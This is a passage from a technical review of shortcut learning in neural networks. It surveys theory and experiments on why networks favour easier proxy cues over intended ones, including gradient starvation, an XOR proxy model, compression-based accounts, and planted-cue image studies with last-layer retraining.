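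In the kernel approximation, where a network's output is a linear function of its weights, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave the effect a general definition. They collect the gradients of the outputs on all training examples in a matrix, multiply each row by the example's label, and factor the result as USVᵀ (a singular value decomposition). Each row of Vᵀ is a feature. The matching entry sⱼ of S is the feature's strength, and column j of U lists how much of it each example contains. The response zⱼ adds up the model's outputs, each multiplied by its label and by the example's entry in that column. If zⱼ* is the response at the end of training, then feature i starves feature j when

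dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0.

In other words, making feature i stronger lowers the trained model's response to feature j.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that a stronger feature suppresses a weaker one in a setting with two classes and two features, if the features overlap slightly in the examples. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large weights. Because of the overlap, the examples that mainly contain the weaker feature also contain a little of the stronger one. Strengthening the stronger feature therefore helps the model classify these examples, so it relies less on the weaker one. Without the overlap, each example would contain only one of the features, and strengthening one would not affect the other.

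The theorem compares the end states of training for different strengths. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking from step to step. The equations for α and β do show this. The theorem's features are directions in a matrix, which need not correspond to properties like color or shape. Two cues that always appear in the same proportion, such as the pair in the linear example, count as a single feature, so the theorem can't describe the competition between them.

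This also limits spectral decoupling, the remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues derive, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on two classes of points in a plane, where the best boundary is a curve that uses both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. It still did so with longer training, dropout or a different optimizer, but spectral decoupling restored the curved boundary. Spectral decoupling would not help in the linear example, because the two weights would still receive updates in a ratio of three to one, and the stronger cue would still supply nine tenths of the output.

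In nonlinear networks, the harder cue can lose its influence altogether. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, study inputs whose coordinates are independent of one another within each class. One coordinate separates the classes at a simple threshold. At least one other also separates them perfectly, but requires a more complicated rule, for instance when it is zero in one class and either −1 or +1 in the other. If training an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer converges, it converges to the solution that maximizes the smallest margin for a fixed total size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues prove that this solution uses only the coordinate with the threshold, however many of the others there are. Training for longer would therefore not make the network use the harder cues.

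### An XOR signal with a linear proxy

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, track the competition between the cues throughout training. Each input in their model has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive or (XOR) of the first two coordinates, +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third coordinate is a proxy that matches the label except in a small share λ of the examples, and the remaining coordinates are random noise.

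| x₁ | x₂ | Label | x₃ in regular examples | x₃ in exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The XOR rule is always right, so it is more predictive than the proxy. But it is less available, because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label, so a network has to combine them.

The network has p neurons and computes f(x) = (1/p)·Σ aⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x), where wⱼ is the vector of neuron j's input weights and aⱼ is its output weight. All weights start small, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains both layers. Each batch contains only new examples, so the network can't memorize the exceptions, whereas the network in Allen-Zhu and Li's model did. Training goes through three phases.

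In the very short first phase, all margins are close to zero, so all examples contribute equally to the gradient. The gradient pushes a neuron's proxy weight by about a·(1/2 − λ), which has the same sign as the output weight a. Proxy weights that started with the opposite sign cross zero, and then the two weights of each neuron reinforce each other.

In the second phase, this reinforcement makes the proxy weights grow exponentially. The XOR signal grows at a similar percentage rate but starts much smaller. A neuron receives a gradient toward XOR only from examples where its total input is so close to zero that x₁ and x₂ decide whether it is active. At the start, the share of such examples is on the order of 1/√d, or about one in a hundred with 10,000 coordinates. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is the sign of x₃ on nearly all inputs, although nothing has yet slowed the XOR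 signal's growth.

The third phase takes up most of training, and here the proxy does suppress the signal. The margin is now about +γ on regular examples and −γ on exceptions. Regular examples push the proxy weights up and exceptions push them down, so the net push is proportional to

(1 − λ)/(1 + e^γ) − λ/(1 + e^−γ).

With 1% exceptions and γ = 2, this is about 0.118 − 0.009, which is positive, so the proxy continues to grow. Each exception pulls with a strength of 0.88, more than seven times that of a regular example, but there are too few exceptions to stop the growth. The regular examples would also support the XOR rule, but their pull shrinks roughly as e^−γ. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the signal's growth also shrinks exponentially with the margin, so the signal stays tiny for the rest of the run.

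They prove that after order log(d)/η steps, accuracy is at least 1 − d^−C on regular examples and at most d^−C on exceptions, for a large constant C. As d grows, these accuracies tend to 1 and 0, so the network does much worse on exceptions than the 50% expected from random guessing. An earlier proof showed that about d examples, times a power of log d, are enough for such a network to learn XOR when there is no proxy. That amount of data is no longer enough when the proxy is present.

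The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so exceptions must become vanishingly rare as the number of coordinates d grows. The value of 1/log(d) falls slowly, from 0.22 for a hundred coordinates to 0.07 for a million, but the condition describes only the limit of large d and gives no cutoff for a network of a particular size. The theorem also covers only a particular length of training, so the network could still learn XOR later.

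### When exceptions make up a constant share

Only the third phase depends on exceptions being so rare. If exceptions make up a constant share λ of the examples, the net push on the proxy eventually reaches zero, at a margin of γ* = log((1 − λ)/λ). This margin is 2.2 for 10% exceptions, 4.6 for 1% and 6.9 for 0.1%. At that point, the pushes from regular examples and exceptions cancel out on the proxy, but they add up to 2λ(1 − λ) on the XOR signal because the XOR rule is right for both.

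LaBonte and Muthukumar analyze a single idealized neuron whose proxy weight has reached this balance. The signal grows exponentially at the rate R = 2λ(1 − λ)γ* and overtakes the proxy after a time of log(√γ*/s₀)/R, where s₀ is the signal's initial size. For s₀ = 0.001, this takes about 18 units of time with 10% exceptions, 84 with 1% and 570 with 0.1%. So rare exceptions delay the harder cue but do not prevent the neuron from learning it. The calculation ignores the signal's own effect on the margins, and there is still no proof for the full network.

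Simulations with 100 coordinates support this picture. When the share of exceptions was large enough, the proxy weights first rose and then fell, and several neurons learned the XOR signal around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly but retained the proxy. Its neurons split into two sets, one with large signal weights and one with large proxy weights.

LaBonte and Muthukumar think this split could explain why deep feature reweighting works. That method retrains only the last layer of a trained network, which could raise the influence of neurons that already carry the intended cue. Another common remedy is to discard regular examples, which increases λ. The split also means a network can answer the exceptions correctly and still respond to the proxy. In messier data, where the intended cue is sometimes faint, the remaining proxy neurons might determine the answer.

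### The cue with the shortest description

The proofs so far follow the weights. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask instead which solution a learner should prefer if its aim is to compress the data. Imagine sending someone the labels for a set of pictures they already have. One can first send a model that predicts the labels and then the information needed to correct its predictions. With N examples, the total length in bits is

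L + N·c,

where L is the length of the model's description and c is the average number of bits per label that the model leaves to be sent. A simple model has a small L. An accurate model has a small c, which matters more as N grows.

Suppose the proxy has a short description Lₚ and costs cₚ bits per label, while the intended cue has a longer description Lᵢ and costs fewer bits per label, cᵢ. The two totals are equal at

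N* = (Lᵢ − Lₚ)/(cₚ − cᵢ),

which is the gap in complexity divided by the gain in bits per label. If the intended cue takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per label, the crossover comes at 50,000 examples. With less data the proxy gives the shorter total, and with more data the intended cue does.

If the intended cue is always right and the proxy is wrong on a fraction λ of the examples, the gain is −λ·log₂(λ) − (1 − λ)·log₂(1 − λ) bits per label. The table applies this formula to a complexity gap of 5,000 bits.

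| Proxy is right in | Gain in bits per label | Examples at the crossover | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of examples | 0.469 | 10,700 | 1,070 |
| 98.7% | 0.100 | 50,000 | 650 |
| 99.9% | 0.011 | 438,000 | 440 |
| 100% | 0 | None | None |

If the cues are perfectly redundant, the gain is zero. Using the intended cue then takes 5,000 more bits whether there are a thousand examples or a billion, so more data of the same kind never causes a switch. If even a tiny share of the examples are exceptions, enough data will cause a switch, but in this example the learner needs hundreds of exceptions. A few dozen would take fewer bits to encode one by one than to explain with a better model. This agrees with the multi-view theory, in which networks memorize rare examples instead of learning the cue that would explain them.

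### Tests on colored digits

To turn this into a prediction about real networks, Marty and colleagues need to measure L. They measure it separately for each cue, on data in which they shuffle the other cues. They train a network on a growing number of examples, test each version on the next batch, and add up how much its loss exceeds the final loss. The sum is large if the network needs many examples to learn the cue. Complexity in this sense is close to availability, since it depends on the network and how it learns.

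Marty and colleagues tested the prediction on a version of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added color. The network has to tell whether a digit is below 5. In the first setting, the digit's shape always gives the correct label, and the color matches the label in 75% of the images. As predicted, small networks with two hidden layers relied on color when they had little data and on shape when they had more. To find where the networks switched from color to shape, the researchers shuffled one cue at a time in the test images and recorded which shuffle reduced accuracy more.

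They then repeated the comparison with more and less reliable cues. When the color was noisier, for example, the networks stopped relying on it at a smaller dataset size. Across all configurations, including those with the watermarks described below, the predicted and observed switching points were close to equal, with a correlation of 0.976.

This is good evidence that how fast a network learns each cue alone predicts which one it will use when both are present. However, measuring complexity requires training a network from scratch many times, so the tests cover only small networks and one simple task. The theory also predicts an abrupt switch between cues, because each candidate model uses only one kind, but the trained networks switched gradually and used both near the crossover.

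### When more data makes a model less robust

The same formula predicts that more data can harm a model when the most accurate solution on the training data relies on a complicated proxy and the intended cue is simpler but less accurate.

In Marty and colleagues' second setting, 15% of the labels don't match the digit, so shape alone can give at most 85% accuracy. The images come from two environments with opposite color codes. Red means "5 or above" in one and "below 5" in the other. The environments are equally common, so color is useless by itself. But each image also carries one of 50 watermark patterns that occur only in its environment. A network that memorizes which environment each of the 100 patterns belongs to can use the color to predict every label, including those that don't match the digit.

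Perfect prediction saves 0.61 bits per label compared with using the shape. If the watermarks took 20,000 more bits to learn, the crossover would come at about 33,000 examples. In the experiment, the networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the watermarks with more data. Larger sets of watermark patterns delayed the switch. After switching, a network is more accurate on the original kind of data but will fail in an environment with new watermarks or a new color code.

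A model can therefore rely on a simple proxy when the amount of data is below a lower limit, and on a complicated proxy when it is above an upper limit. Marty and colleagues note that restricting the data can protect a model from the complicated proxy, but a designer would have to know both limits to do this in practice. The upper limit exists only if the complicated proxy carries information that the intended cue lacks, as the surgical ink does in D'Amour and colleagues' skin-lesion example. If the intended cue already predicts every label, no proxy can do better, so additional data do not favor switching to one.

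Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large and varied dataset makes the intended cue easier to learn, because the model has already learned some of the necessary structure. The crossover would then come earlier. But pretraining could also make a complicated proxy easier to learn, and the experiments don't test either effect.

### Randomness in the training procedure

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, attribute part of the outcome to the size of the training batches. They treat each example as a player with two strategies, in which its gradient mainly trains either the part of the network that handles the intended cue or the part that handles the proxy. The payoff is the reduction in the example's own loss, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Under their assumptions, the proxy strategy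 wins in the long run if every step uses the full dataset, but the intended-cue strategy wins if each step uses a small random batch. This is because the intended-cue strategy happens to be common in some small batches, which gives it a chance to succeed.

The proofs assume that the two parts of the network already exist, and they use squared error instead of logistic loss. In an experiment on colored digits, where color matched the label in 90% of cases, test accuracy was 97.10% for a network trained on the full dataset at each step and 98.06% for one trained in batches of 128. Color alone would give only 90%, so both networks must have relied heavily on the digits. The gradients of the full-dataset network still separated the images by color, while those of the batch-trained network separated them by digit.

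This doesn't contradict the XOR theorem, in which the proxy wins under batch training. That theorem requires very few exceptions and very large batches, which leave little randomness in each step, so it doesn't cover the small batches that favor the intended cue in the game.

Li and colleagues also found that random noise in the images increased reliance on color. That result may not hold for every kind of noise. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) treats wrong labels, noisy observations of a true cue, and irrelevant extra inputs as separate changes to the data.

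### Comparing the theories

| Account | Setting | Why the easier cue wins | What can bring in the harder cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Network treated as linear in its weights, two overlapping features | Strengthening one feature lowers the response to the other | A penalty on large outputs |
| Morwani and colleagues | Infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, at the end of training | The simple cue alone gives the largest margin | Removing the simple cue from the input |
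| LaBonte and Muthukumar | Two-layer network, fresh examples, one signal and one proxy | The proxy grows first and then weakens the gradient | A constant share of exceptions (preliminary) |
| Marty and colleagues | Idealized learner that compresses the labels | Its description is shorter | Enough examples in which the proxy fails |
| Li and colleagues | Ready-made subnetworks, squared error | Its strategy is stable under full-batch training | Randomness from small batches |

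The accounts agree most clearly about perfectly redundant cues. Morwani and colleagues show that unlimited training does not bring in the harder cue, and the compression account implies the same for unlimited data. The accounts are also compatible when the proxy has exceptions. Any constant share of exceptions makes the crossover finite, which is consistent with the XOR simulations, where the signal appeared late. The XOR theorem applies before that point, when exceptions are too rare for the amount of training.

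They differ on what happens to the proxy once the network has learned the intended cue. An ideal compressor drops the proxy if the intended cue predicts every label, because describing both would waste bits. In the XOR simulations the network kept the proxy, and the gradual change in Marty and colleagues' own networks is closer to that result than to a clean replacement. A designer therefore can't assume that enough exceptions to teach the network the right rule will also remove the proxy.

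These results all concern supervised learning, and the proofs for specific networks cover only one or two layers or a linear approximation. In reinforcement learning, an agent's own actions influence which examples it sees. An agent that has learned to run right may seldom touch a coin placed elsewhere, so informative exceptions could be rarer in its experience than in the levels.

The theories also differ in how they measure a cue's ease. Tachet des Combes and colleagues consider how often the cue occurs, Pezeshki and colleagues its strength in the gradients, and Marty and colleagues how many examples a network needs to learn it. The XOR signal is hard because no single coordinate predicts the label. These measures can rank the same cue differently. For example, watermarks appear in every image of the second digit experiment, so they are as frequent as possible, but the networks needed a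 great deal of data before relying on them.

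## Experiments on image and synthetic classifiers with planted cues

The proofs don't cover deeper networks. To find out which cues those networks rely on, researchers plant two cues in the training data and then separate them in a test.

A network's test accuracy depends on how the test separates the cues. Suppose a network for two equally common classes follows cue A and ignores cue B. If the researcher shuffles A among the test images, so that it carries no information about the label, accuracy drops to 50%. If A always points to the wrong class, accuracy drops to 0%. Shuffling B does not change accuracy. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that blanking out A is harder to interpret. If A is a handwritten 0 or 1, for example, the black square that replaces it looks more like a 1, which has fewer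 white pixels, so the network may still be responding to the square.

### Near-total reliance on the simplest cue

The most extreme early result comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020), which measures a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary a classifier needs to use it. A linear cue has one class below −0.1 and the other above 0.1, so a single threshold separates them. A 5-slab cue arranges the two classes in five alternating bands, which take four pieces to separate.

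In one synthetic dataset, each of the 50 coordinates is enough on its own to classify every example. One coordinate is linear, and the other 49 have five slabs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the linear coordinate. Shuffling that coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others left their outputs almost unchanged. A network with 2,000 hidden units relied on a single linear coordinate and ignored 249 slab coordinates. The networks could learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the linear coordinate was missing.

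Shah and colleagues stacked handwritten digits from MNIST on photographs from CIFAR-10, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks classified the combined images by the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, can tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The preference persisted when the simple cue was less reliable. In another dataset, the linear coordinate allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab coordinate allowed 100%. The networks still used only the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, above that coordinate's limit, so they must have memorized many of the training examples it misclassifies. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change the outcome. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks also memorized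 single-view examples.

Ensembles of these networks also relied only on the simplest cue. In the multi-view theory, averaging helps because networks trained from different seeds rely on different cues, but here the networks from every seed relied on the same one.

In the same year, Hermann and Lampinen studied what networks represent internally when images contain several predictive cues, such as color, shape and texture. According to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, when two cues were equally predictive, a network usually came to represent the one that a linear classifier could read more easily from the untrained network. Some networks also relied on a less predictive cue because it was linearly related to the label and the more predictive cue was not. This suggests that one can measure part of a cue's availability before training.

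### Varying predictivity and availability separately

In Shah and colleagues' data, the simple cue is a different kind of cue from the others, so its advantage is hard to measure. Hermann and colleagues built a dataset in which they could set separate numerical values for a cue's predictivity and availability.

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden values, zₚ for the proxy and zᵢ for the intended cue. Both follow bell curves with a variance of 1, centered on yμₚ and yμᵢ, and have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The sign of each value is a guess at the label. Its predictivity ρ is the probability that this guess is right, and depends only on μ. For example, μ = 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9 and μ = 1.04 gives 0.85. The network doesn't receive the two values themselves. Its input is a vector of 100 numbers,

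x = αₚ·wₚ·zₚ + αᵢ·wᵢ·zᵢ,

where wₚ and wᵢ are random directions of length 1. The factors αₚ and αᵢ amplify the cues. Increasing αₚ makes the input vary more with the proxy, but the proxy predicts the label no better than before. Hermann and colleagues can also make a cue less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input.

The proxy carries some information, so using it is not in itself a mistake. When the proxy has a predictivity of 0.85 and the intended cue 0.9, the best possible classifier gives the intended cue about 2.5 times as much weight as the proxy. This classifier is right in 90.7% of cases, only slightly more than the 90% for the intended cue alone.

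To measure a network's reliance on the proxy, they test it on 900 combinations of zₚ and zᵢ, evenly spaced on a grid. If ŷ is the network's answer, written as +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(zₚ)| − |average of ŷ·sign(zᵢ)|.

Reliance is +1 for a network that follows only the proxy and −1 for one that follows only the intended cue. Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier.

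When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could also prefer a less predictive cue. Hermann and colleagues found a shortcut bias when the proxy had a predictivity of 0.85, the intended cue had 0.9, and the proxy was amplified 64 times as much. This bias measures how much more a network relies on the proxy than the best possible classifier does. That classifier has a reliance of about −0.67 in this setting, so a network with a bias of 0.5 would still lean slightly toward the intended cue.

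Deeper networks trained on the same data had a larger bias. Linear networks were relatively unbiased, but a single hidden layer with a ReLU or tanh nonlinearity was enough to produce a bias. These results are averages over ten runs.

The next experiment encoded the two hidden values in pictures. The color of a circle encoded the proxy, the color of a square encoded the intended cue, and the size of each shape determined how available its cue was. A ResNet-18 became more biased toward the circle as the circle grew relative to the square. At a size ratio of four, it was biased toward the circle even when the circle was the less predictive cue. This could help explain why image classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

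### What the kernel theorem explains

Hermann and colleagues also analyze a very wide network with one hidden layer in the kernel approximation. They ask how sensitive the learned function is to a small change in each cue's amplification. Let a₁ and a₂ be the amplifications of the two cues. For a ReLU network, they derive that the sensitivity to cue 1 is greater than the sensitivity to cue 2 exactly when

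a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂.

Availability and predictivity therefore trade off as a product. A cue with a predictivity of 0.85 needs only about 1.24 times the amplification of a cue with 0.9 to have the greater influence in this sense. The formula gives the direction of the bias but predicts its size poorly, because the two cues' derivatives first differ at the ninth. It also assumes that the values vary little within each class and uses a quadratic approximation of the exact kernel.

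The theorem that linear networks have no availability bias is consistent with the two-weight example, where the stronger cue dominated, because the theorem's measure reflects only changes in the shape of the learned function. Under the theorem's assumptions, a linear network can learn just one pattern of outputs, proportional to a₁²μ₁z₁ + a₂²μ₂z₂. Rescaling a cue makes this pattern larger or smaller without changing its shape, so the measured sensitivity is zero, even though the pattern gives a cue with three times the amplification nine times the weight. The linear networks in the experiments probably had little bias for a different reason. Their two cues disagree in some training examples, so the data determine a best combination of the cues, and training can approach it however strongly each cue is amplified.

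### A correlated cue that does no harm

If availability matters this much, a cue that perfectly predicts the label in training may have no effect on a network when another cue is easier to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by using the same kinds of images sometimes as the easier cue and sometimes as the harder one.

Prediction depth measures how difficult an image is for a trained network. At each layer, a classifier predicts the image's class from the labels of the 29 training images with the most similar internal representations. The prediction depth is the layer from which this prediction no longer changes. The dataset average was 1.1 for Japanese characters with a white patch in one class, 2.2 for digits, 3.9 for clothing, 5.0 for Japanese characters without the patch and 6.8 for CIFAR photographs.

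Murali and colleagues then stacked pairs of images, with the proxy on top and the intended cue below, and trained a ResNet-18 on each combination. Both cues always matched the label. For the test, they blanked out the proxy.

| Proxy (depth) | Intended cue (depth) | Accuracy without the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
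| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters with patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

Although all the proxies were perfectly predictive, the networks relied on the easier ones and ignored the harder ones. Digits were a harmful proxy when clothing was the intended cue, but when digits were the intended cue and photographs were the proxy, the networks relied much more on the digits.

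The cues in the last row are closest in difficulty, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues report that models trained with different seeds relied on different cues for this pair. The multi-view theory predicts this for cues of similar strength, but the evidence is only four runs of one pair. Models already relied almost completely on the easier cue when the gap was 1.7 layers, between digits and clothing.

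Which cue is easier to learn also depends on the network. In an example from Murali and colleagues, every even digit has a white patch at the bottom left and every odd digit has one at the bottom right. A fully connected network learns to use the patch. A network that processes small pieces of the image without regard to their position can't use the patch's location, so the patch doesn't harm it.

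A rule based on difficulty alone works when both cues are perfectly predictive. For proxies with exceptions, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition that combines strength and predictivity. In the early stages of training, the network learns the proxy faster if

βₚ·(2α − 1) > βᵢ,

where βₚ and βᵢ are the strengths of the proxy and the intended cue, and α is how often the proxy matches the label. A proxy that matches in 90% of examples has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the intended cue. The condition covers only the start of training, and the compression account gives reasons why a network with enough data may switch later.

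### How the optimizer changes the outcome

An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Gradient descent with momentum adds part of each step to the next. Adam scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients, and Muon balances the update across the directions of a weight matrix. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* compares the three on networks with one hidden layer.

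In one task, the label is the majority vote of 17 independent signals. An additional cue, stronger than any single signal, matches the label in about 90% of training examples but only half of test examples. In another task, the label depends on a pair of signals, and a misleading cue matches the label in about 65% of training examples. The table shows accuracy on test examples where the cue contradicts the label.

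| Optimizer | Majority task | Pair task |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 35.7% | 81.7% |
| Adam | 38.3% | 72.3% |
| Muon | 24.7% | 83.4% |

Muon relied most on the misleading cue in the majority task but did best against it in the pair task, so neither the optimizer nor the cue alone explains the result. All three optimizers reached about 80% overall in the majority task when the cue was absent from training, so they could learn from the 17 signals. The tasks differ in several ways, including how often the cue is right, so the comparison can't show which difference reverses the order.

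In the pair task, three different pairs determine the label, in 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. On the rarest pair, Muon reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for momentum and 56.0% for Adam. When the weights from the background inputs, which contain only noise, were kept at their random starting values, accuracy rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for momentum and 88.6% for Adam. Muon's advantage therefore depended on the networks being free to adjust to the noise. In a third task with many irrelevant inputs, all twenty optimizer settings stayed near 50% on the hardest group of examples. Fixing the weights from those inputs raised the three main optimizers to between 68% and 71%.

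These results come from three seeds and shallow networks, so they don't support a general ranking of optimizers. They do show that the same network can learn different rules from the same data depending on the optimizer. The learning rate may matter too. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that large learning rates make networks more robust to misleading cues. In its training data, the intended cue is always right and the proxy is sometimes wrong, so the networks could learn from the exceptions.

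### Whether the losing cue is absent or merely unused

In an image classifier, the layers before the last turn an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer combines these numbers linearly into a score for each class. The earlier layers can carry information about a cue even when the network's answers ignore it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with deep feature reweighting, which replaces only the last layer and trains the new one on a small set of images in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. If the new last layer can use the intended cue, the earlier layers must have contained information about it.

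The first test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. One network was trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. When tested on every pairing of bird and background, it was 38.4% accurate on the worst pairing. When the birds stood on a plain gray background, the same network reached 94%, close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. It could recognize the birds, but land and water backgrounds often overrode that information in its predictions. However, both networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and may have learned to recognize birds there.

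Experiments with stacked images avoid this complication because the networks start from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues put a 0 or a 1 above another digit, a piece of clothing, or a photograph of a car or truck. The lower image always matched the label. When the upper digit also always matched it in training, the network misclassified every test image in which the two halves indicated different labels. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy for the lower digits and the clothing, but not for the cars and trucks. When the upper digit was wrong in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy for all three kinds of lower image.

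These findings are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who examined only the networks' answers and not what a new last layer could extract. A network whose answers depend entirely on a simple cue may still have learned something about the harder one.

In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) found a case where much of the information does seem to be missing. The network had to classify photographs of cars, trucks, cats and dogs. Each photograph came with one of two digits, one for cars and cats and the other for trucks and dogs. The network used the digit to narrow the choice to two classes and the photograph to choose between them. When a dog came with the digit for cars and cats, the network classified it as a cat 99% of the time.

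On test images with all combinations, accuracy was 49.2%. Retraining the last layer raised it to 68.1%, compared with 87.8% for a network trained on the photographs alone. The original network still distinguished vehicles from animals with 96.8% accuracy, so it had retained the distinction it needed in training. Learning to tell a car from a truck was far less useful, because the digit always distinguished them.

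Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, checked each layer for the cue that the network does not rely on, again with digits and photographs of cars and trucks. A linear classifier could predict the photograph's class with some accuracy from the early layers of a normally trained network, but less accurately from the later ones. Their method, the feature sieve, tries to remove the simple cue early in the network. A small auxiliary network learns to predict the label from an intermediate layer. At regular intervals, training changes the layers before it so that the auxiliary network assigns the same probability to every class. This erases the cues that are easy to extract at that layer, so the main network has to use others.

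With the sieve, the later layers carried more information about the photographs, but the network's answers improved only modestly. When Tiwari and Shenoy randomized the digit in the test images, accuracy was 62.4% with the sieve and 58.1% without it. For colored digits, where color was the easier cue, accuracy with random colors rose much more, from 57.0% to 99.5%. In both tests, they had chosen the sieve's settings using images with the unwanted cue randomized, which required knowing which cue to suppress. For photographs of human activities with typical backgrounds, they chose the settings using ordinary training images, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds still rose from 35.3% to 65.8%.

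### What this means for the claim of suppression

The strong version of the claim that a proxy suppresses learning of the intended cue holds in these experiments only when the proxy has no exceptions and is much easier to learn. Under other conditions, the networks learned the intended cue well enough for a new last layer to use it. This is consistent with gradient starvation as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, because a model's output can respond weakly to a cue that its earlier layers still represent.

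The large effect of 1% exceptions also fits the XOR simulations, in which networks used the harder cue when there were enough exceptions. Shah and colleagues' experiment with a less reliable linear cue seems to conflict with this, since their networks ignored better cues despite many exceptions. But the linear cue was ambiguous in a tenth of their examples, where its value was close to the threshold, whereas the wrong digits in Kirichenko and colleagues' images clearly indicated the other class. Shah and colleagues' networks could also memorize the difficult examples. No one retrained the last layer in that experiment, so it remains possible that the networks had learned something about the slabs.

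Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear classifier can extract some cues even from an untrained network, so extracting a cue from a trained network does not prove that the network learned it. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a further comparison for the stacked images and concluded that their networks had learned a nontrivial representation of the lower half.

Last-layer retraining also improved results on standard benchmarks. In a set of celebrity portraits where blond men make up 1% of the images, the worst accuracy for any combination of hair color and gender rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. Later work found gains even when the last layer was retrained on data that seemed as unbalanced as the original training set, which suggested that retraining itself might correct the bias.

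Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tested this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) by varying the balance of both datasets. Retraining brought a clear gain only when the second dataset had a larger share of examples that contradict the proxy. On two of the four benchmarks, worst-group accuracy after retraining correlated at more than 0.9 with that of a network trained entirely on data with the same balance. Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to methods that indirectly balanced the data, for instance by giving more weight to examples the first network got wrong.

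### From planted cues to natural images

Natural images rarely allow such clean tests. A researcher can swap the upper half of a stacked image without changing the lower half, but the shape and texture of a cat come from the same pixels. Planted cues also tend to differ greatly in difficulty, as a digit and a photograph do. The experiments compare two kinds of cue, whereas a photograph may contain hundreds. It is also unknown how often large datasets contain an easy proxy without exceptions. This matters because, in the stacked images, the difference between 99% and 100% agreement determined whether the cars and trucks were recoverable.

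Hermann and colleagues selected images from Waterbirds to control how well the background predicts the bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in unusual surroundings fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or removing the background's color raised that accuracy. Availability thus influences which cues networks use in realistic pictures too, although the researchers still chose the two cues and set how predictive each was.

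In an ordinary dataset, no one knows how predictive every cue is, so a model can't be compared with the best possible classifier. Its reliance on the background may then be partly justified. When Kirichenko and colleagues reduced an ImageNet classifier's reliance on backgrounds, its accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly, because backgrounds help identify the objects in them. They also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images without their usual textures. The share of answers based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Retraining the last layer only reweights existing features, so reweighting accounted for only part of the possible change.

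Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs and measured how well it separated patients from healthy people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 when the patients had a drain and 0.74 when they didn't, and heat maps showed that its early layers responded to the drains. This is good evidence that the network used the drains, but the gap of 0.20 doesn't measure their effect alone, because patients with and without drains may also differ in how visible the condition is. With a planted cue, the researchers could have compared the same X-ray with and without a drain.

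## Experiments on language models trained on confounded text

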